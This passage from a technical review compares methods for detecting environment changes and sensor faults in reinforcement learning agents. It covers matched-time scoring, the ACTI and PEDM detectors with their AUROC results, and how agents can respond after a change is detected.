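The bound often flagged unfamiliar views rather than changes in the environment. During training the agent had always crossed the map from left to right, so its world model had very little data on the door from the far side. When the agent could see through the open doorway from that side, the unfamiliar view set off the alarm, although that part of the environment hadn't changed. The researchers then trained an agent from both sides of the map, and accuracy rose to 0.91 with the same detector.

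This is the largest improvement in the study, and it came from better training data. But Zollicoffer and colleagues knew which view was missing, and they concede that a detector of unforeseen changes can't assume such knowledge. An exploration method such as Plan2Explore might supply the missing experience without that knowledge, but training would take longer.

### Matched-time scoring

Prediction error rises and falls during an ordinary episode, so detectors can also appear to find changes that never happened. A simulated lander, for example, may be harder to predict when it touches the ground than when it is falling. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 in the first third of an episode and 2 afterwards. Comparing later scores with earlier ones gives an AUROC of 0.76 even if nothing has changed.

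Mittag and colleagues designed *OOD-RL-Bench* to remove this effect. They pair each episode that has a fault with a fault-free episode that uses the same random seed. They compare the two episodes' scores only over the same time steps, a method known as matched-time scoring. Any rise that would happen without the fault appears in both episodes and cancels out.

One study tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, using a single trained policy. To measure how the detectors score when there is no fault, it also labelled the last two-thirds of each clean episode as faulty. On these episodes, a detector that estimates how quickly similar trajectories diverge scored an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM, ensemble disagreement and three others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

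On episodes with real faults, the trajectory-divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 with ordinary scoring to 0.539 with matched-time scoring, so nearly all of its apparent success came from timing. PEDM's average fell from 0.935 to 0.874 but was still the highest of the eight detectors.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag and colleagues repeated the clean-episode test with ten policies in each of six environments. Eight of the 15 detectors falsely detected faults in clean episodes, including PEDM and the paper's own detector, ACTI. Ensemble disagreement and a single model's prediction error passed this time. The scoring method also changed the conclusions. In a pilot with ordinary scoring and one policy, giving the detector the agent's chosen action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matched-time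 scoring and ten policies, the gain was 0.01.

Zollicoffer and colleagues found that latent surprise tends to be highest in the first few steps of an episode, when the model has little history to predict from. Some of the changes they tested, including the friction changes, began at the first step, so part of the measured response could be this ordinary early error.

A deployed robot's monitor can compare each score with the average for that time step in recorded clean episodes, since it has no clean copy of the current episode. Mittag and colleagues found that this gave a slightly higher AUROC and triggered alarms about 16 steps earlier than using one average for the whole episode. This method suits a robot that repeats a task on a fixed schedule better than one that wanders around a building.

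### What made ACTI work

ACTI uses two models of the environment. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reverse model recovers the current state from the next state and action. The detector takes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a transition, measures how far it is from its normal value at that time step, and averages this deviation over the last 20 steps. Taking the difference is meant to cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in both directions, leaving only the abnormal ones.

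ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. A version with only the forward model did just as well and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. They credit the improvement to the way both versions correct the error for the time step, include the action and average over steps.

Averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC on medium-severity faults from 0.929 to 0.969, but also lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Calibrating and smoothing the errors helped most with the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. An engineer with an ordinary prediction model may therefore gain more from this processing than from building a second kind of model.

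### Results for each kind of fault

The overall averages come from the four faults described earlier. The researchers also report results for faults that only some environments could support, and the table gives matched-time AUROCs for three of these in LunarLander.

| Fault | State reconstruction error | Ensemble disagreement | Single model's prediction error | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
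| Some readings shuffled in time | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| Every movement scaled up | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 0.552 | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 | 0.724 |

State reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a single state and rebuild it. The autoencoder doesn't use the action or the previous state, so it can't detect when a familiar state follows an action that shouldn't have led to it.

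Ensemble disagreement is close to chance on both changes in dynamics, as expected from the corridor example, because it doesn't use the outcome. On the same fault in Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, disagreement scored 0.587 and a single model's prediction error scored 0.868. This is good evidence that an engineer who has an ensemble should compare its predictions with what happens.

Every detector had difficulty recognising sensor readings that were reported several steps late. In LunarLander, disagreement scored 0.518 and a single model's prediction error scored 0.688. PEDM did best in *OOD-RL-Bench*, at 0.697. A late reading looks normal on its own, so a detector can recognise it only by checking whether it fits the latest action.

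The fault most like Lock changes what happens after one particular action. *OOD-RL-Bench* scaled up the lander's movements only on steps when the policy fired the main engine. PEDM was again the best detector, but its AUROC was only 0.636 and its alarm never went off before the episode ended. Most steps were normal, so the few faulty ones had little effect on an average over the whole episode. Comparing errors separately for each action might work better. On a similar fault in a simplified version of Breakout, ACTI scored about 0.90 and PEDM 0.60, but ACTI scored no higher than 0.65 on Acrobot.

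A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise alarms late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when every movement was scaled up, but it took 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. The benchmark had set PEDM's threshold at the highest score seen in held-out clean episodes. A detector that summarised recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps. In the later study, all but one of the detectors had thresholds that about 5% of clean steps would cross. PEDM's average delay in that study was 12.5 steps, on a different set of faults.

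### From alarm to response

The detectors described so far only raise alarms, but Yang's *Changepoint-Aware World Models* tests what an agent should do next. It uses a CUSUM alarm to monitor DreamerV3's dynamics loss, and the alarm detects a doubling of gravity 200 to 1,000 frames after the change.

Yang chose the dynamics loss because latent surprise on individual new transitions was "too weak and noisy" to trigger the alarm reliably. Zollicoffer and colleagues' alarm uses that same signal, but in a different setting. Their agents saw images, and many of the changes were visible at once, whereas Yang's walker received body measurements and its changes affected only the dynamics. Zollicoffer and colleagues' results for damping on Quadruped also suggest that one-step surprise can be weak for changes of this kind.

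The dynamics loss is less noisy because it averages the same divergence over a batch of stored experience, which may also explain the delay. Yang's agent had about 150,000 transitions in memory when gravity changed. If training sampled its memory evenly, experience from the first 1,000 frames after the change would make up less than 1% of each batch.

Yang compared three responses in a simulated walker, with three runs each. The agent either kept training on all its data, discarded all but its latest 10,000 transitions, or kept its data but restarted its dynamics model from scratch. The table gives average return after each change.

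| Change | Period after the change | Kept everything | Discarded old data | Restarted the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 frames | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | Next 60,000 frames | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 frames | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| | Next 60,000 frames | 173 | 467 | 440 |

Discarding old data worked best early on, and later it worked about as well as restarting the model. In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known moment of the change. Yang tested the whole system, in which the alarm triggers the response, only with doubled gravity. In that test, it beat the agent that kept all its data by about 203 points over the last 60,000 frames.

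The milder change described earlier, a 50% rise in gravity, is more informative about relevance. Much of the old experience was still valid after this change, so discarding it reduced the final return by a fifth.

Yang suggests that the size of the CUSUM statistic could help an agent decide whether to discard data. This is worth testing, but the statistic measures how wrong the model has become, which may not reflect how useful the old data still is. Waiting to see whether the return recovers would be a more direct test, but after a severe change the agent would perform badly while it waited.

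### Whether any test uses return

None of these experiments labels a change by its effect on the agent's return. Zollicoffer and colleagues, like Danesh and Fern, label time steps by whether the change has happened. Mittag and colleagues grade each fault on five levels by how much it alters the recorded states or the executed actions. They set the levels before running any detector, so they couldn't choose levels that favour one method. However, a fault that has a large effect on the states may not cause a large loss of reward.

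Danesh and Fern come closest to separating harmful changes from harmless ones, because they report the policy's average return under each fault. They tested eight faults in each of seven environments, leaving out faults that made the agent fail soon afterwards because those are trivial to detect. In LunarLander, the average return fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with noisy sensors and to 81.0 with altered engine power. The return fell in all 56 cases, so the benchmark has no harmless changes and can't show whether a detector ignores them.

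Domberg and Schildbach's robot experiments also included only harmful changes. The TwoRoom test of ACTUS had the opposite limitation, since its shifts were real but barely affected success. Hristov and colleagues labelled events by whether they were physically possible, not by whether they affected task success.

A detector can do well or badly on the same benchmark depending on which changes are labeled as ones to detect. Suppose the benchmark consists of Repaint, Lock and Swap, and the detector sums squared pixel error. If all three changes are labeled, the detector does well because its score rises after each one. If only changes that cause regret are labeled, Repaint is a false alarm. Repaint scores 30 while Lock and Swap score 2.56 each, so the AUROC for separating harmful changes from harmless ones is 0.

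The designs also leave out changes that affect only reward. Mittag and colleagues confirmed that changing only the rewards left their detectors' scores unchanged, because none of them takes reward as input. The AUROC of a CUSUM detector that monitored reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. If the reward in the corridor moved to the other side of the door, the best of the 15 detectors would miss the change.

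Even the sensor faults in the ACTI study provide little evidence about return. For three of the four faults in the main comparison, Mittag and colleagues corrupted the recorded readings after the episode had finished, so the faults couldn't have affected the agent's actions or reward. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, could have changed the reward.

A test based on regret would need to apply every fault while the agent is acting, then compare the old policy's return with that of an agent retrained under the fault. The retraining would take a lot of compute. The ACTI study had 39 usable combinations of environment and fault, each at five levels of severity, so training a new agent for each case would take 195 agents, compared with the 60 trained in the study.
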